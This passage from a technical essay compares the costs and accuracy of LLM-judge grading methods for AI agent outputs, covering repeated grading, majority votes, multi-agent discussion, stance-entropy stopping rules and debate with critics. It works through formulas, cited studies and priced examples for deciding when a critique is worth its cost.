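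*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) tested a knockout tournament without debaters. In each match, the judge scored two answers side by side, and the higher-scoring one advanced. An answer's final score was its average over all its matches. When the judge scored each pair in both orders, which doubled the computation, the scores' correlation with expert grades was 0.475, compared with 0.405 under direct grading, averaged over three Llama judges and two kinds of task. But for the largest judge on machine translation, direct grading had a much higher correlation, 0.397 against 0.268. These judges are now old, and the translation result shows that extra matches can add noise.

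Even a knockout costs more than five times as much as direct grading in this example. A developer ranking agents on long records could grade every output directly and use debates only for pairs of agents whose average grades are too close to tell apart.

### The same money spent on repeated grades

The simplest other way to spend the money is to grade the same output several times. At Fable 5.2's rates, one critique costs as much as 2.4 direct grades on the long record and 4.9 on the short answer. Caching makes repeated grading relatively cheaper, because for each extra grade the judge rereads the stored record and writes little. With Haiku 5.5 and caching, four direct grades of the long record cost $0.0041, and one critique with a verdict costs $0.0040. Repeated grades can also run at the same time, so they add no waiting.

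Whether they improve the verdict depends on the kind of error. If each grade differs from the true quality by a shared error b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of k grades has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/k.

On a ten-point scale with bias b = 1 and noise σ = 2, a single grade has a typical error of 2.2 points. Averaging five grades reduces this to 1.3, and averaging 25 reduces it to 1.1. Averaging more grades can't reduce the error below 1 because it doesn't remove consistent biases, such as a judge's tendency to overrate neatly formatted answers.

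A majority vote on a pass/fail verdict has the same limit. Suppose a judge accepts half of an agent's wrong outputs 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Taking the majority of five grades lowers the first rate to 16% and raises the second to 84%. The verdicts become more consistent, but the judge still accepts 50% of wrong outputs overall.

A critique can do better than repeated grading by pointing out a flaw the judge keeps missing, but only if the critic detects it. A critic that is a copy of the judge may miss it too. Developers can estimate how much repeated grading could help by grading some known wrong outputs five times each. If an output passes all five times, more grades from that judge probably won't catch the error, and the output is a good test of whether a critic helps.

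### Voting against discussion

Most comparisons of repeated answers with argument concern group discussion, not debate before a judge. In Morandi's, for example, voting did as well as discussion with a fifth of the calls. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on questions that require several facts. A vote among three independent answers from the same model scored higher on average than standard discussion for seven of the ten models, with gaps of at most 2.6 points in either direction. The discussions probably used more tokens, because they added rounds of reading and revision. A version of the discussion in which the agents took opposing perspectives scored below a single answer for all ten models.

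Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, report both accuracy and tokens for different ways of ending a discussion. Three, five or seven agents took turns for up to five rounds on 100 questions from each of four datasets. Their new rule, stance entropy, ends the discussion once the answers are concentrated enough. It calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

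where pᵢ is the share of agents that support answer i, and stops when H falls below

θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where H_max is the value of H when all answers have equal support and n is the number of agents. With four possible answers, H_max is 2. For three agents, θ is 0.69, and a two-to-one split has an H of 0.92, so only a unanimous answer ends the discussion. For seven agents, θ is 1.25, and a four-to-three split, at 0.99, is enough.

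The table shows results for three agents on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. With early majority, the debate stops as soon as most agents agree. With stated confidence, the debate runs all five rounds and the answer with the highest average confidence wins. In the last row, if the agents disagree after the first round, GPT-5-mini scores each agent's arguments on eight criteria.

| Decision method | GPT-5-mini agents: accuracy | Tokens | Phi-4 agents: accuracy | Tokens |
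|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 90.8% | 550 | 55.0% | 269 |
| Early majority | 91.2% | 1,369 | 60.4% | 1,393 |
| Unanimous agreement | 91.0% | 1,388 | 60.6% | 1,670 |
| Stance entropy | 91.0% | 1,388 | 62.0% | 1,287 |
| Stated confidence | 91.0% | 5,885 | 60.6% | 3,595 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 91.2% | 1,423 | 67.2% | 1,309 |

For GPT-5-mini, the judge method used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single answer and scored 0.4 points higher, a difference well within the variation between runs. On questions about legal contracts, a single answer reached 83.4% accuracy, while no three-agent method exceeded 80.6%.

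The small Phi-4 model gained 12 points with the judge, but the judge, GPT-5-mini, was a much stronger model. Scalable oversight concerns the opposite case, in which the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. GPT-5-mini answered 90.8% of the same questions correctly by itself, using 550 tokens, so anyone with access to it would do better to ask it directly.

The single agent in these comparisons has a smaller token budget because it answers only once. Three independent answers from GPT-5-mini would take about 1,650 tokens, so a vote among them would have been a fairer control. Bilgin and colleagues also count only the tokens that models write. Each agent in a discussion must read the others' arguments too, so the true difference in token use is larger.

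Stance entropy saved tokens mainly in larger groups. With seven Phi-4 agents on a harder exam with ten options per question, it used 3,150 tokens and reached 45.0% accuracy, while early majority used 4,801 and reached 43.2%. Neither method tests how a judge's verdicts on an agent's output change when a critic attacks that output. The doubled consultancy of Elasky and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and it brought no significant gain.

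### The price of an avoided mistake

Whether a critique is worth its price depends on how many wrong acceptances it prevents. If c is the extra cost per verdict, s the share of outputs that are wrong, and f the fall in the judge's false acceptance rate on those outputs, then

cost per wrong acceptance avoided = c / (s × f).

Debate is worth paying for when the cost of preventing one false acceptance is less than the harm that acceptance would do. This cost depends on s, the share of outputs that are wrong, because a critique can prevent a false acceptance only when the output is wrong. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a developer who divides by f alone will underestimate the cost by a factor of 20.

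For example, in Elasky and colleagues' best code result, one critique cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 65% to 30%, so f = 0.35. Adding a Fable 5.2 critic to a Haiku 5.5 judge on a 20,000-token record costs about $0.24.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong acceptances avoided per 1,000 verdicts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, as in the experiment | 91 | $2.64 |
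| 5% | 17.5 | $14 |
| 1% | 3.5 | $69 |

The same fall may not occur with other models or with long agent records. If f were 0.10 instead, the price at a 5% error rate would be $48. A Haiku critic would cost about $0.003 more than a direct grade, but it would be a copy of the judge and so less likely to catch what the judge misses.

This rule leaves out any extra false rejections. If g is the rise in the false rejection rate on correct outputs, A the harm of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, the net benefit per verdict is

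s × f × A − (1 − s) × g × R − c.

If a wrong acceptance costs $50, a false rejection costs $5 of a reviewer's time and g is 0.02, a critique gains $0.54 per verdict when 5% of outputs are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, it loses $0.16, partly because there are few mistakes to catch and partly because almost every output is correct and the critic might wrongly attack it. A debate that saves money can therefore start to lose money as the agent improves.

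### Debating only the uncertain cases

A developer can spend less by grading every output directly and holding a debate only when the grade is uncertain. Bilgin and colleagues describe DOWN, a 2025 system that starts a group discussion only when a model is unsure of its answer. Gao and colleagues' method starts a discussion only if the agents' answers differ, then limits it to the first step on which they disagree. For each of the ten models, it averaged 1.3 to 6.5 points more than the best alternative. Narrowing the discussion also contributed to that gain, so the result does not show how much came from skipping discussion of the easy questions.

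For grading, split votes are probably a better sign of uncertainty than the judge's stated confidence, since a judge can report 0.99 confidence in a mistake. One version would work as follows:

1. A cheap model grades each output three times.
2. If all three grades agree, the developer accepts that verdict.
3. If they differ, a stronger critic writes a critique and the judge decides again.

In this invented example, an agent produces 1,000 records of 20,000 tokens each, and 100 of the records are wrong. Haiku 5.5's votes are split on 200 records, 40 wrong and 160 correct. They are unanimous for accepting another 30 wrong records and for rejecting 20 correct ones. Fable 5.2 is the critic.

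| Scheme | Cost | Wrong records accepted | Correct records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three Haiku grades | $7 | 50 | 50 |
| Debate on split votes only | $55 | 42 | 28 |
| Debate on every record | $242 | 30 | 45 |

Compared with the majority vote, debating the split cases avoids 8 wrong acceptances for $48, or $6 each, and also reduces false rejections. Debating everything avoids another 12 for a further $187, or about $16 each, but adds 17 false rejections. Debating only the split cases makes sense if a wrong acceptance costs the developer $10, and debating every record makes sense if it costs $1,000.

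The scheme misses the 30 wrong records that all three grades accepted. Repeated grading cannot remove these shared errors, and they never reach the critic. Sending a random sample of the unanimous acceptances to debate would help to estimate how many there are. In this example, 30 of the 750 unanimous acceptances (4%) are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain only two wrong records on average. A sample of 200 would contain eight on average and cost another $48.

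Screening also has to be cheap. If C_g is the cost of grading an output in the first stage, C_d the cost of a debate and u the share of outputs sent to one, the scheme costs less than debating everything only when

u < 1 − C_g / C_d.

Grading each output directly and debating only the uncertain cases can cost less than debating every output. Three Haiku grades cost less than a cent and the debate costs $0.24, so this saves money unless nearly every case is uncertain. With Fable 5.2 in every role, a direct grade costs $0.18 and a debate costs $0.42, so starting with a single grade saves money only if fewer than 58% of the cases go to debate. Three Fable grades at full price cost $0.54, which is more than debating every output from the start.
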